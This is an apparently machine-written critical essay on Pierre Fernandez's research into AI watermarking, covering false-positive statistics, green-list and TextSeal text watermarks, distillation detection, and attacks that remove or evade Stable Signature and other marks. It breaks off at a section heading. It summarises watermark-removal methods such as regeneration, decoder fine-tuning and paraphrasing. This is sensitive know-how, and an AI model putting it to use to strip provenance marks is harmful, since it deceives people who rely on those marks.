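# Pierre Fernandez on the robustness and limits of AI watermarking

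## What Fernandez says watermarking is for

Digital watermarking hides a signal in an image, a recording or a text. People do not notice the signal, but a matching program called a detector can find it. The name comes from papermaking in thirteenth-century Italy, where a wire in the mould thinned the wet sheet and left a mark visible against the light. Digital watermarking appeared in the early 1990s, when rights holders wanted to stop unauthorised copying on the growing internet. Generative AI has revived interest in it. A company that runs an image generator can mark every picture the generator makes, so anyone with the detector can later recognise those pictures.

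Pierre Fernandez builds watermarking systems at Meta. He did his doctorate jointly at the company's Fundamental AI Research laboratory (FAIR) and Inria, the French research institute for computer science. His thesis, *Watermarking across Modalities for Content Tracing and Generative AI*, is dated January 2025. He was still at FAIR in June 2026, when he gave the talk *What We Need From Watermarking Research to Scale Image Provenance* at CVPR, a large computer-vision conference. He co-authored Stable Signature, AudioSeal and Pixel Seal, three of Meta's watermarking methods, so he knows the subject first-hand and has a stake in it.

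Most current image watermarks use two neural networks trained together. The embedder hides a short string of bits in a picture by changing its pixels very slightly. The extractor reads the bits back, even after the picture has been compressed or resized. In the talk, Fernandez gives an example with 100 bits. The extractor gets 95 right on a marked image and 51 on an unmarked photograph, about what random guessing would give, so a threshold of 80 separates the two.

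### The alternatives

Metadata is the most familiar alternative to watermarking. The industry standard, C2PA, attaches a signed record to a file stating who made it, when and with what. The signature is extremely hard to forge, but a screenshot or re-upload often strips the record. Fernandez cites a 2018 count by the company Imatag that found copyright metadata on 3% of images on the internet. He thinks metadata suits photographers who want their pictures traced back to them, but is much less suited to AI content "in the wild".

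Forensic detection needs no cooperation from anyone. A classifier looks for traces that a generator leaves by accident, such as odd frequencies in an image or unusual word probabilities in a text. These classifiers are brittle. Fernandez describes a case where saving generated images as JPEGs reduced a leading detector's accuracy to chance, because all the natural images in its training data had been JPEGs. He also expects forensics to get worse as generators improve and their artefacts disappear.

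Fingerprinting also does not change the content. A program computes a compact code from each picture, stores it in a database and later looks for a match. The owner of a generator would have to store a code for everything the generator produced, and an altered copy may no longer match the code stored for the original.

A watermark is carried in the pixels and needs no database. But someone has to add it first, and most of the problems with Fernandez's argument stem from this requirement.

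### Robustness, security and what the attacker knows

Robustness is a watermark's ability to survive ordinary processing such as compression, resizing and cropping. Security is its ability to resist people who deliberately try to remove, read or forge it. Someone who computes the right noise can remove a watermark that survives every crop a social network applies. In 2026, Fernandez devoted a slide titled "Robustness ≠ Security" to this distinction, with definitions from a 2005 paper by Cayre and colleagues.

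How hard an attack is depends on what the attacker knows, and Fernandez's thesis distinguishes three levels. A white-box attacker has the whole system, including the network weights. A black-box attacker can only submit content and see the output, for instance through a public interface. A no-box attacker has neither kind of access, and so never learns whether an attempt worked. In his 2026 talk, Fernandez shows only two levels. He calls white-box "extremely easy to attack" and black-box hard but not impossible. In the talk, black-box means that the attacker knows nothing, which the thesis calls no-box.

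### The argument

Fernandez wrote *What Lies Ahead for Generative AI Watermarking* in 2024 with Anthony Level and Teddy Furon, one of his doctoral advisers. They say watermarking's "undeniable advantages" over forensics and fingerprinting make it inevitable. They see open questions about how to use and trust a detection, and how to make different companies' systems work together.

In his thesis, Fernandez argues at greater length that a watermark should survive better than traces left by chance, because its traces are deliberate. One can also prove statistically that its false alarm rate is low, whereas a forensic classifier's rate can only be estimated from past errors. He says outright that watermarking is not foolproof against attacks, but maintains that they always reduce quality somewhat. He writes that the most capable adversaries, "mafia organizations or belligerent countries", can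 train their own generators and will add neither watermarks nor metadata. Forensic classifiers will fail there too, because they will have no examples to learn from.

Fernandez says watermarking should dissuade "99% of the population" by making removal complicated and deliberate, and perhaps a crime. He borrows the motto "keep honest people honest", which Hollywood popularised in the 2000s when it defended copy protection.

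The point about capable adversaries seems right. If no method catches a state that trains its own model, it is odd to hold that against watermarks in particular. We still need to check whether watermarks beat the alternatives, and whether deterring honest people does much about the harms that worry Fernandez.

### Two comparisons from the doctorate, and newer ones

Fernandez bases the claim that watermarking is superior on two results from his doctoral work, both first reported in 2023 papers. In the first, watermarking traced about eight times as many cropped copies to their originals as fingerprinting did, when the crops kept 50% of the image. In the second, Stable Signature detected as many generated images as a forensic method did after cropping, resizing and compression, but with a false positive rate 10 million times lower. If the forensic method wrongly flagged one ordinary picture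 in a hundred, Stable Signature would wrongly flag one in a billion.

The fingerprinting result is the weaker support. It comes from a chapter on "active indexing", a hybrid method that imperceptibly alters images before release so that a fingerprint database finds them more easily. It supports marking content in advance, but only indirectly supports using a watermark on its own. The eightfold advantage also depends heavily on which fingerprint is used. Recall cannot exceed 100%, so fingerprinting alone found at most one cropped copy in eight.

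Newer fingerprints can do far better than that. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested a crop that keeps 70% of each side, or about half the area. The image descriptor DINOv2-S still ranked the right original first among 98,985 images in 91% of cases, and the copy detector SSCD did so in 98%. An eightfold gain over those rates is impossible. The set-ups differ, however, since Kazempourradi and colleagues searched their database exactly, whereas Fernandez points out that search at very large scale has to be approximate.

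They also ran watermarks and fingerprints on the same altered copies:

| Medium | Watermark | Fingerprint |
|---|---|---|
| Images | TrustMark returned its key for 62% | DINOv2-S identified 61% |
| Audio | AudioSeal returned its exact key for 24% | Chromaprint identified 67% |
| Video | Video Seal passed a test for the expected key on 92% | Fingerprints added almost nothing |

This comparison is not quite fair to watermarks. The same benchmark rates Meta's Pixel Seal as a better-balanced image watermark than Adobe's TrustMark, and recovering AudioSeal's exact 16-bit key is harder than detecting that a mark is present. Still, watermarks do not outperform fingerprints in every medium. The two methods also fail on different copies, and together they covered 69% of the images.

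Fernandez's second objection to fingerprints is that they need to "store everything" and do not scale. Storage looks like the smaller problem, since Kazempourradi and colleagues put a DINOv2-S descriptor at 1.5 kB and the cost of computing a million of them at 66 cents. False matches are the bigger problem, because every item added to the database is another chance to match the wrong thing. With ten million items, keeping false matches to at most 1% of queries requires an error rate of about one in a billion per comparison, which is lower than their data could measure.

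His case for watermarking over forensics is much stronger, and it has independent support. In *AI-generated Image Detection*, Guo, Hu and colleagues (2024) compared five passive detectors with four watermark detectors, including Stable Signature, on four datasets. They applied eight common alterations, such as compression, noise and blur, and three adversarial attacks. The watermark detectors outperformed the passive ones in every scenario, and the most robust watermark detector ran about a hundred times faster than the most robust passive one.

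That test assumed that every generated image carried a watermark, which is often false outside the laboratory. *Abductive Corroboration of Probabilistic AI Models for Forensic Synthetic Media Detection* (2026) reports a check of 200 images from OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 for SynthID, a watermark that Google developed and OpenAI was then introducing. The checker flagged no real images, as Fernandez would predict, but it flagged only 36 of the 200 generated ones, mostly because the rollout was incomplete and the others had no watermark. One passive detector in the same study had strong recall and no false alarms on part of the data, though the study warns against concluding that its true false-alarm rate is zero.

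A watermark can also complement metadata. Microsoft modelled 60 combinations of provenance methods under attack, and 20 of them gave high confidence, according to The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably*. Those 20 needed either a valid C2PA record on the file or a watermark that points to such a record stored elsewhere. The watermark makes it possible to recover the metadata after someone has stripped it from the file.

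### Who is left after deterring 99%

The 99% is a figure of speech, and Fernandez gives no source for it. It is also a share of people, but the harm they do matters more than their number. If the remaining 1% cause most of the damage, deterring everyone else would prevent little of it.

Fernandez names fraud, impersonation and the swaying of public opinion as harms, and in the 2026 talk he adds "internet pollution". Deterrence is best suited to pollution, because people who flood a site with generated pictures mostly use popular tools and have little reason to remove the watermark. It also suits casual fakes. The thesis reproduces one example, the viral picture of Pope Francis made with the commercial generator Midjourney. A platform could have labelled that picture if it had carried a watermark and the platform had checked for one.

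Fraud is harder to stop with watermarking. Someone who fabricates a photograph for a court case needs only one image to pass, and has good reason to spend ten minutes on it. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026), a study of synthetic legal evidence, describes an obvious method, which is to make the picture with a strong generator and then have a second model on one's own computer repaint it slightly. This removes the watermark and the picture looks the same, so removal doesn't always reduce quality in a way a judge could see. The forger can also avoid the watermark altogether by starting with an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. The same study supports Fernandez on forensics, though, because its three specialised detectors were unreliable and all did worse than general-purpose AI models. Some fraudsters surely won't bother to remove or avoid the watermark and will be caught,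 but nobody knows how many.

Fernandez has already set aside hostile states, which account for a good part of the attempts to sway opinion with AI-generated content. That leaves partisans and pranksters with ordinary accounts. He also sees a risk that labeling some content could lead people to give undue weight to fakes that no detector catches.

Outside assessments roughly agree with Fernandez. Brookings' *Detecting AI Fingerprints* says the realistic goal is to make evasion harder, so that most AI content becomes identifiable, and predicts that watermarks will be "of limited use in high-stakes settings". The Mozilla Foundation rates invisible watermarks "fair" as a tool against the harms of undisclosed AI content.

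The Hollywood analogy supports Fernandez's case less than he suggests. A studio loses money roughly in proportion to how many people copy, so stopping casual copiers saves it a lot of money even when experts get through, whereas a single convincing impersonation can do serious damage. Watermarking also shares a weakness with copy protection, because one expert can make a removal tool that everyone else can use. In 1999, DeCSS, a small program that anyone could download, broke the encryption on DVDs, and after that copying them took no skill. TDWI's *What Is AI Watermarking?* (2026) similarly finds little in the history of digital rights management to suggest that watermarks will stay ahead of removal. The DVD watermarks that Fernandez describes earlier in the thesis served a different purpose, which was to trace a leaked film to the particular copy and so to whoever had received it. The analogy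 does support his legal point that once removal takes a deliberate act, a legislature can forbid it.

### "Not truly problematic"

In their 2024 abstract, Fernandez and colleagues write that robustness "is not truly problematic" and that the field should prioritise other questions over it. This is a stronger claim than the conclusion one could draw from the points above, that watermarks help even though people can remove them.

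By "robustness" Fernandez seems to mean more than survival of compression and cropping, which the methods handle fairly well. When he makes the same point about priorities in his thesis, he uses the phrase "robustness to adversarial attacks". A few pages later he puts security first among the open questions and calls it a "conceptual problem" that letting outsiders detect a watermark also helps them remove or forge it.

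Edelman, Zhang and Barak (2023), in *Watermarking in the Sand*, report a proof that strong watermarking is impossible under natural assumptions, which they expect to become more realistic as AI improves. This does not refute Fernandez, who asks only for a watermark that most people will not bother to remove. But that is still a security requirement, because the watermark deters people only while removal stays "complex enough", in his words. Free tools could change that within months, and the 99% would no longer be deterred if a photo app could strip a watermark at the press of a button.

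Gesny and Giboulot (2026), of Inria in Rennes, argue in *Do Modern Post-Hoc Watermarking Methods Beat Broken-Arrows?* that robustness and security matter more in real-world use than an extremely low false-alarm rate, the property Fernandez prizes most. *Watermarking Without Standards Is Not AI Governance*, by Nemecek, Jiang and Ayday (2025), shares his view that governance is neglected, but ties it more closely to the engineering than he does. It argues that companies have weak incentives to deploy watermarks that are robust and open to audit, and that without standards watermarking may amount to symbolic compliance. A regulator who relied on the 2024 abstract would have little reason to set a robustness standard.

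## False positives: the guarantee he asks of a detector

Fernandez wants to prove a detector's false positive rate, the probability that it flags content with no watermark. In his thesis, he uses the example of Facebook, where people upload billions of images a day, to explain why this rate has to be very low. A detector that flags one unmarked image in a thousand would raise millions of false alarms a day, far too many for staff to review.

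Measurement alone can't confirm the much lower rates that a platform needs. If a detector raises no false alarm on n unmarked images, one can conclude with 95% confidence only that its true rate is below about 3/n. Confirming a rate of one in a billion therefore takes about three billion images, all known to be unmarked. A proof avoids the need for such a test by calculating how unmarked content will score, but the result is only as reliable as the proof's assumptions about that content.

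Other watermarking researchers, such as Gesny and Giboulot, also fix the false alarm rate first and then look for the detector that catches the most marked images at that rate.

### Matching bits in an image

The detector counts how many of the bits it extracts from an image match the owner's key. Fernandez's basic test assumes that each bit from an unmarked image has a 50% chance of matching, independently of the others, so the number of matches follows a binomial distribution. With the threshold from his talk, at least 80 matches out of 100, the false positive rate is about 5.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, or one unmarked image in 1.8 billion.

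Stable Signature hides 48 bits in each image. The probability that at least 41 of them match by chance is 3.1 × 10⁻⁷, so a detector with that threshold would wrongly flag about 310 of every billion unmarked images. The same calculation gives each image a p-value, the probability that unmarked content would score at least as high. An image with 44 matching bits has a p-value of about 8 × 10⁻¹⁰. The detector flags an image when its p-value is at or below the false positive rate the operator has chosen.

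Bits extracted from real images can break the assumption. Suppose the extractor favours certain values, so that each bit of an unmarked image matches the key 60% of the time. The chance of at least 41 matches rises to about 1.3 × 10⁻⁴, or 400 times the stated rate. Correlation between bits can also raise the false positive rate. If the 48 bits came in 24 pairs that always matched or failed together, the rate would be about 1.4 × 10⁻⁴.

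The coin calculation is exact when averaged over all possible keys, even if the extracted bits are biased. If the owner picks the key by tossing 48 fair coins, the number of bits that match any fixed extracted string follows the same distribution as the number of heads in 48 fair tosses. But a company marks its images with a single key. If the extractor returns similar strings for most natural photographs, a key close to those strings will cause many false alarms, while most other keys will cause almost none.

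In *The Stable Signature*, Fernandez and colleagues (2023) found that the extractor's output bits were biased and correlated, so they added a final layer that centres and decorrelates the outputs. This should make the bits behave more like fair coin flips, but removing correlation does not make them fully independent.

Tracing images to individual users makes false matches more likely. When a company gives each of its M users a different key, the detector compares each image with all M keys. If one comparison gives a false match with probability p, the chance of at least one false match is 1 − (1 − p)ᴹ. With 100,000 users and a threshold of 41 matching bits out of 48, about 3% of unmarked images would be traced to an innocent user. Keeping the overall rate below one in a million requires a threshold of 46 bits. The detector would then miss the mark if compression or cropping changed more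 than two bits.

According to NeuronFeed's *Meta's Stable Signature watermark fails accuracy tests*, the security researcher Neal Krawetz found in an outside test that the method was less accurate than claimed. The abstract of *The Stable Signature* claims more than 90% accuracy on images cropped to 10% of their content, at a false positive rate below one in a million. NeuronFeed gives no error rate for Stable Signature and doesn't describe the test, so it is unclear whether Krawetz found missed watermarks, which would be a weakness in robustness, or false alarms, which would contradict the guarantee.

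The figures in NeuronFeed's account concern other systems. Krawetz reportedly found that Google's SynthID detected about 95% of marked images, compared with a claimed 99.97%, and that Adobe's TrustMark raised false alarms on 10–20% of unmarked images despite a claimed bit accuracy of 96%. The two TrustMark figures aren't comparable, because bit accuracy measures how well an extractor reads marked images and puts no limit on false alarms. Krawetz's result isn't evidence for or against the 48-bit test without a false positive rate measured at a stated threshold.

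### Counting green words

Text watermarks use the choices a language model makes as it writes. The model produces one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and at each step it gives every token in its vocabulary a probability. In 2023 John Kirchenbauer and colleagues published a method that uses a secret key and the last few tokens to put a fixed share of the vocabulary, say a quarter, on a "green list", then makes those tokens somewhat more likely. The list changes with the preceding tokens, but anyone with the key can rebuild each list and count the green tokens. About a quarter of the tokens should be green in ordinary text, and more in marked text.

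The original detector used a Z-test, which measures how many standard deviations the count lies above the expected number and converts that to a p-value using the normal curve. According to Fernandez, researchers had checked its false positive rate on only about 500 unmarked texts. Even zero false positives in 500 texts would show only that the rate is below about 0.6%.

Fernandez and four co-authors ran a far larger check in *Three Bricks to Consolidate Watermarks for Large Language Models* (2023), which became a chapter of his thesis. They took 100,000 Wikipedia passages in several languages, each 256 tokens long, and tested every passage with ten keys. False positives were much more common than the Z-test predicted.

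The Z-test's use of a normal curve is part of the problem. Suppose 14 of a text's 20 tokens are green, when five would be expected by chance. The standard deviation is 1.94, so the count is 4.65 standard deviations too high, and the Z-test gives a p-value of about 1.7 × 10⁻⁶. The exact binomial probability is 3.0 × 10⁻⁵, nearly 18 times as large. The Z-test underestimates it because the normal curve is symmetrical, while the distribution of a count with a one-in-four chance per token has a longer tail on the high side.

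Exact tests did not fully close the gap between theoretical and measured false-positive rates, because some texts are repetitive. One of the unmarked passages listed species of thrips, a kind of insect, and every line began with the same few tokens. The same tokens always produce the same green list, so the detector counted one coincidence many times and returned a p-value of 10⁻²¹. This is another form of the correlated-bits problem. The team therefore scored each combination of preceding tokens and current token only once. The measured rates then matched the theoretical ones, except in a version whose green list never changes, where the measured rate was still slightly higher.

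*Three Bricks* is good evidence for calibrated tests, but it also gives reason to doubt that a theoretical false positive rate is a guarantee. The Z-test had such a rate, and it took a large measurement to show that it was wrong. A million results from 100,000 texts can't confirm rates much below one in 100,000, so at lower rates the repaired test also depends on its assumptions.

A stricter limit on false positives also makes a detector miss more watermarked texts. At a false positive rate of 10⁻⁵, the detector identified 76% of answers with a fairly strong watermark whose green list depended on the four preceding tokens. After the team replaced 30% of the tokens at random, it identified 3%. When the green list depended on only one preceding token, the detector identified 77% before the replacements and 30% after, but using so few preceding tokens also makes a model more likely to repeat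 itself.

Tracing a text to one of many users was even harder. At an overall false-positive rate of one in a million, the green-list method identified the right user for 64% of texts when there were 100 users and 55% when there were 10,000.

### TextSeal

*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026), published in May, relies on the same kind of statistics. Fernandez and Tom Sander contributed equally to it. TextSeal builds on Gumbel-max sampling, which Scott Aaronson and Hendrik Kirchner devised for language models. The program uses the secret key and the preceding tokens to compute a random-looking number R between 0 and 1 for each candidate token. It then raises R to the power 1/p, where p is the model's probability for that token, and writes the token with the highest result.

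Suppose the model gives "big" a probability of 90% and "large" 10%, and their numbers are 0.5 and 0.9. "Big" gets 0.46 and "large" 0.35, so the program writes "big". If the number for "big" had been 0.3, its result would have been 0.26 and the program would have written "large". Averaged over keys, the program still picks each token with exactly the probability the model gave it, whereas a green list changes those probabilities.

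To detect the mark, a program recomputes R for each token in the text and adds up −ln(1 − R). Watermarked text tends to contain tokens with a high R, so its total is high. In unmarked text, R is uniformly random and each term averages 1. The total for T tokens then follows a Gamma distribution with shape T, which gives an exact p-value. For 100 unmarked tokens, the total averages 100, and the probability that it reaches 150 is about 6 × 10⁻⁶.

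With Gumbel-max sampling, the same prompt and key always produce the same answer. To restore variety, TextSeal switches at random between two keys, and the detector combines the scores under both. The detector also gives more weight to tokens where the model's uncertainty, or entropy, was high. When one token is almost certain to come next, R hardly affects the choice, so the token carries little evidence. A small auxiliary model estimates the entropy at each position. In one comparison, this weighting lowered the median p-value from about 1.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 6 × 10⁻⁷.

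With entropy weighting, the total no longer follows a Gamma distribution exactly. Sander and colleagues approximate it with a Gamma distribution of the same mean and variance, so the stated false positive rates again need to be checked by measurement. They tested a million unmarked Wikipedia passages of 256 tokens. Without entropy weighting, the measured rates followed the stated ones down to about 10⁻⁴, and they report that the weighted detector was well calibrated too. At a threshold of 10⁻⁴ one expects 100 false alarms among a million passages, but at 10⁻⁶ only one, which is too few to check the rate. The test is therefore good evidence for someone who screens a few thousand documents, but much weaker evidence for a platform that needs an error rate of one in a billion.

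Even at a false positive rate of 0.1%, which Fernandez calls unacceptably high for Facebook, TextSeal caught only 63.3% of the marked answers to questions in five languages. The answers averaged about 150 tokens, and longer texts would give the detector more evidence.

His preference for provable rates also affects the comparison between TextSeal and its main rival, SynthID-Text, which Google uses in Gemini. SynthID-Text has two detectors: one gives p-values, and the other is trained on examples to estimate the probability of a watermark. Sander and colleagues used only the first, because the second offers no controlled false positive rate. TextSeal's lead is therefore over only one of the two detectors.

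Many documents mix human and machine writing. The human part dilutes the signal, so TextSeal also searches the document in overlapping windows of different lengths. Each extra window adds a chance of a false alarm, as each extra user's key does for images, so the detector has to correct for the number of windows. A 12,000-token document contains roughly 960 windows. If the detector relies on the best one, it multiplies that window's p-value by 960, then by three because it tries three search strategies.

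Sander and colleagues hid one block of 400 marked tokens in Wikipedia text, having generated the block at a setting that strengthens the watermark. A test of the whole document failed to reach p = 0.01 once the document exceeded about 4,000 tokens, whereas the window search still gave a p-value below 10⁻⁴ at 12,000. In documents of 8,000 tokens, the search also found the mark when they split the block into three pieces. With five pieces of about 80 tokens each, the correction outweighed the evidence. The search is therefore much better at finding a pasted page than scattered sentences.

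### Detecting distillation

Distillation means training one model, the student, on the outputs of another, the teacher. If those outputs carry a watermark, the student picks up a faint preference for the choices the watermark favors, and the teacher's owner can look for that preference. Fernandez and his co-authors call this effect "radioactivity".

To test it, Sander and colleagues had a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solve 5,000 mathematics problems with TextSeal switched on. They trained a smaller Qwen model on the 2,352 solutions that passed their quality checks. Then they ran the same solutions through the Qwen model and scored the token it rated most likely at each position, again leaving out repetitions. The p-value was 3.7 × 10⁻¹¹⁰, or 2.1 × 10⁻⁸⁴ without entropy weighting. Training on the watermarked solutions still raised the Qwen model's score on a set of school mathematics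 problems from 64.5% to 79.9%.

No experiment can check a probability of 10⁻¹¹⁰. The Wikipedia test checked probabilities down to about 10⁻⁴, and it used ordinary passages rather than a student's predictions. With more than a million tokens, even a small dependence between them could change the exponent a lot. Still, the conclusion that the student inherited the watermark would hold even if the probability were wrong by many orders of magnitude.

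Access is a more serious limitation, because this test needs the student's weights and its training texts. Earlier experiments in Fernandez's thesis, with a green-list watermark, show how much this access helps. When 1% of the training data was watermarked and the investigator knew the training texts, the p-value was below 10⁻³⁰ with access to the weights and below 10⁻¹⁰ through a public interface. With the weights but not the texts, watermarking 5% of the data was enough for a p-value below 10⁻⁵. Detection without either required a larger share of watermarked data.

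These tests also assume that the student's developer doesn't try to remove the watermark. In *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (ACL 2025), Pan, Liu and colleagues studied developers who do. They found that a targeted paraphrase of the training data eliminated the inherited watermark. Canceling the watermark's influence while the student generates text also eliminated it, and preserved what the student had learned.

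Their study predates TextSeal, so it does not show that TextSeal would fail in the same way. The correction leaves the student's weights unchanged, so a test with access to the weights might still find the watermark. But a company that secretly distilled a competitor's model is unlikely to share them. The distillation test looks most useful against careless copying, or in a lawsuit where a court can order access.

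### From a p-value to a judgement

The chance that a flagged text is AI-made depends partly on how common marked texts are, so a p-value of one in a thousand does not mean that the chance is 99.9%. Suppose a detector screens a million texts and matches TextSeal's measured performance, catching 63.3% of marked texts and wrongly flagging 0.1% of others. If 10,000 of the texts carry the mark, it flags about 6,330 of them along with 990 unmarked texts, so 86% of its flags are right. If only 1,000 carry the mark, it flags 633 of them and 999 others, so most of its flags are wrong. An unflagged text may still come from an AI model that has no watermark or whose mark the detector missed.

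A low p-value also does not measure how much of a text the AI wrote, because length alone can change it. In one of the thesis's experiments, the typical p-value for answers written entirely by a model fell from about 10⁻⁷ for the shortest to about 10⁻²⁷ for the longest.

Anthropic announced in August 2026 that future versions of its Claude models would watermark their text. Bergmann (2026), in *LLM watermarks will be everywhere soon. Here's what you need to know*, writes that the watermark will help people infer whether, or perhaps how much, Claude was used to create a passage. Even a correct detection doesn't show who wrote the text. The watermark can look the same whether a student asked the model for the whole essay, used it to polish a draft or quoted someone else's AI-written paragraph.

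*Claude Watermarks Your Words, and You Can't Check Them (Yet)* (Stellman, 2026) reports that by November much of Claude's text carried the watermark, but AI companies tightly controlled their detectors and keys. Most people accused based on such a test couldn't run it themselves.

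## Removal, forgery and released models: the case of Stable Signature

Stable Diffusion, an image generator that anyone can download and run, came out in 2022 with a watermark. Its public code generated a picture and then added the mark, which is called post-hoc watermarking. A user could turn the watermark off by disabling one line of that code, and Fernandez uses this as his standard example of what goes wrong with released models.

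Stable Signature, which Fernandez and four co-authors published in 2023, puts the watermark into the model's weights so that there is no separate watermarking step to delete. The value of this approach, called in-model watermarking, for a released model depends on how hard it is to change those weights back.

### How the decoder learns the message

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model. A large diffusion network first produces a latent, a small array of numbers that describes the picture in compressed form. A smaller network, the decoder, then turns the latent into pixels. Stable Signature changes only the decoder.

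The first stage trains an embedder and an extractor together in the usual way, with the watermarked images cropped, resized and compressed before they reach the extractor to make it robust. The team then discards the embedder and keeps the extractor fixed.

In the second stage, the model's owner picks a 48-bit message and fine-tunes a copy of the decoder, which means training it a little further. At each step, the model's encoder compresses a photograph into a latent, and both the original decoder and the copy rebuild the photograph from it. The extractor reads 48 bits from the copy's version. Training then adjusts the copy to reduce

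L = Lₘ + 0.2 × Lᵢ

where Lₘ measures how far the extracted bits are from the chosen message, and Lᵢ measures how different the two rebuilt photographs would look to a person. This takes 100 steps, fewer than 500 images and about a minute on one graphics processor. The owner releases the copy instead of the original, and the pictures it makes carry the message.

The factor of 0.2 sets the trade-off between image quality and robustness. Fernandez measures quality by peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels; a higher PSNR means smaller changes to the pixels. A pixel typically changes by about 8 of 255 brightness levels at 30 dB and by about 13 at 26 dB. Lowering the factor to 0.05 raised the share of correct bits from 90% to 94% after cropping, brightening and compression, but cut the PSNR from 29.7 to 26.8 dB.

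With the standard setting and a false positive rate of one in a billion, the detector found the watermark in 99% of unaltered images. It found it in 84% of images cropped to a tenth of their area, and in 65% after a combination of cropping, colour change and compression. The watermark depends entirely on the model's decoder. People who customise these models usually fine-tune the diffusion network and leave the decoder alone, so the watermark should survive most customisation, but the decoder is small and can be replaced.

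### The attacks in the thesis

Fernandez attacked Stable Signature himself, first through the images and then through the model:

| Attack | Effect on the watermark | Effect on the images |
|---|---|---|
| Rebuilding images with an unrelated autoencoder | Bits fall close to chance only under strong distortion | PSNR below 26 dB |
| Rebuilding images with the generator's own autoencoder | Erased | PSNR above 29 dB |
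| Altering images with access to the extractor | Erased | Less distortion than with an unrelated autoencoder |
| Storing the decoder's weights in 4 bits | 99% of bits still correct | Going below 98% pushes PSNR under 25 dB |
| Deleting 60% of the decoder's weights | 95% of bits still correct | Going below 98% pushes PSNR under 20 dB |
| Fine-tuning the decoder to drop the message | Hard to reduce the correct bits by much | Visible artefacts |

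The first two are regeneration attacks, in which another network compresses a picture and rebuilds it without the hidden signal. The second is much more damaging to his case than one would think from its PSNR. He measured PSNR against the picture an unmarked generator would have made, and the watermark alone had already lowered it to about 30 dB, so the attack lowered it almost no further.

Fernandez calls this a strong assumption because the owner need not release the original autoencoder (the encoder and decoder together). However, his test model used the same public autoencoder that open-source generators use. An attacker would already have had it, and anyone running such a model could replace the marked decoder with the public, unmarked one.

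He also tested collusion, in which two users whose decoders carry different messages average the decoders' weights. Bits survived where the two messages agreed and became random elsewhere. Two random messages agree on about half their bits, so the averaged model would match either user's message on about 36 of 48 bits, usually too few to pass the 41-bit threshold. Fernandez suggests using traitor-tracing codes, sets of messages designed so that a mixture can still be used to identify the users who made it.

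### Does removal always damage quality?

For released models, Fernandez's main evidence that an attack "always damages the quality" was that the fine-tuning attack produced artefacts before it removed much of the message.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2024) soon improved on Fernandez's attack in *Stable Signature is Unstable* by fine-tuning the marked decoder of Stable Diffusion 2.1 on 4,000 public photographs. More than 94% of the pictures it then produced evaded a detector set to allow at most one false positive in 10,000. They kept most of their detail, whereas Fernandez's version of the attack had made pictures blurry.

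The attack took 14 minutes on one graphics processor when the attacker had the model's encoder, which is public for Stable Diffusion, and about six days without it. The attacker only has to do this once, and every later picture comes out unmarked. Up to 66% of the bits still matched, compared with 50% by chance, so someone with many pictures from the same altered model might still find a trace of the watermark.

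Fernandez acknowledges in a footnote that this attack removes the watermark "without compromising much the image quality". That fits his general claim only if "damages" includes changes nobody would notice. Whether the attack damages an image also depends on which picture it is compared with. The watermark itself distorts the image, and Hu and colleagues trained the decoder towards unmarked photographs, so their attack partly reverses that distortion.

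An attacker with access to the detector can remove a watermark with even less damage to the image. Gesny and Giboulot attacked two post-hoc watermarks, TrustMark and Video Seal, the second of which Fernandez co-authored. With full white-box access, they removed the watermarks at a PSNR of around 60 dB, which means a pixel typically changed by a quarter of one brightness level. Removing Broken Arrows, an older method that does not use neural networks, required a change ten times as large (about 40 dB), even though the attacker also had its secret key. These results support Fernandez's advice to keep the extractor private, but they also show that a watermark can be removed without visible damage.

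Attackers can also remove watermarks without access to the detector. A 2024 contest called "Erasing the Invisible", held at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, gave teams 300 marked images in each of two tracks. *First-Place Solution to NeurIPS 2024 Invisible Watermark Removal Challenge* (2025) explains that teams knew the watermarking method but not its parameters in one track, and knew nothing about the method in the other. The judges scored both removal and image quality. The winners removed about 96% of the watermarks. The team that came fifth of 65 removed the watermarks from all 150 of its test images with little loss of quality, according to *Watermark Overwriting Attack on StegaStamp algorithm* (2025). StegaStamp is a post-hoc method, so that result does not directly apply to Stable Signature. But the contest's detector allowed one false positive in a thousand, which made removal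 harder than it would be at the lower rates Fernandez wants.

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, give a theoretical reason to expect such results. This is the full version of the impossibility proof mentioned earlier. They call a watermark strong if no attacker with realistic computing power can erase it without significantly degrading quality, and they prove that no such watermark exists under two assumptions:

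- The attacker can judge whether a candidate output is still a good response to the prompt.
- The attacker can make small random changes that often enough preserve quality, and a long series of them can reach a wide range of good outputs.

The attacker doesn't need the key or any knowledge of the method. After enough changes, the output is close to a random good response and has little connection to the marked one. A detector with a low false positive rate flags very few such responses, so it probably won't flag this one. The proof therefore relies partly on the low false positive rate that Fernandez asks for.

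Both assumptions are plausible for today's models, which can judge pictures and repaint parts of them. But the proof guarantees only that the attack preserves the picture's quality, so the content may change. This makes the attack less useful to someone who needs one exact image than to someone who wants any convincing image of a riot. Gesny and Giboulot found the original version of the attack inefficient, although a simplified one worked far better with much less computation. In experiments, Zhang and colleagues removed three text watermarks and Stable Signature with only minor loss of quality.

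Fernandez is right about crude attacks and about people who only know how to use a photo editor, but better attacks damage the image too little to deter anyone.

### Text models lose the mark by accident

Released language models have the same problem as Stable Diffusion. The green-list and Gumbel-max watermarks in the previous section change how a program picks each token, but anyone who runs the model can pick tokens the ordinary way. A developer who wants to watermark a released model therefore has to train the watermark into its weights.

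Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs*, tested whether such watermarks survive four common changes to open-weight models: quantization, which stores the weights less precisely so that the model fits on cheaper hardware; pruning, which deletes some weights; merging, which combines several models into one; and fine-tuning. They tested watermarks that a model had learned by imitation or reinforcement learning, and others that designers had added directly to the weights. Most survived some of the changes, but none survived all four.

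This result is worse than the attacks on Stable Signature because the users aren't trying to remove the watermark. An image model has a separate decoder that most users leave alone, but a language model's watermark is stored in the same weights as the behavior users want to change.

*Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging* (2026) presents the first watermark designed specifically to survive merging, and tests it over several rounds and with three merging methods. This addresses one of the four changes, in the case where users are not trying to remove the mark.

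### Forging from a single picture

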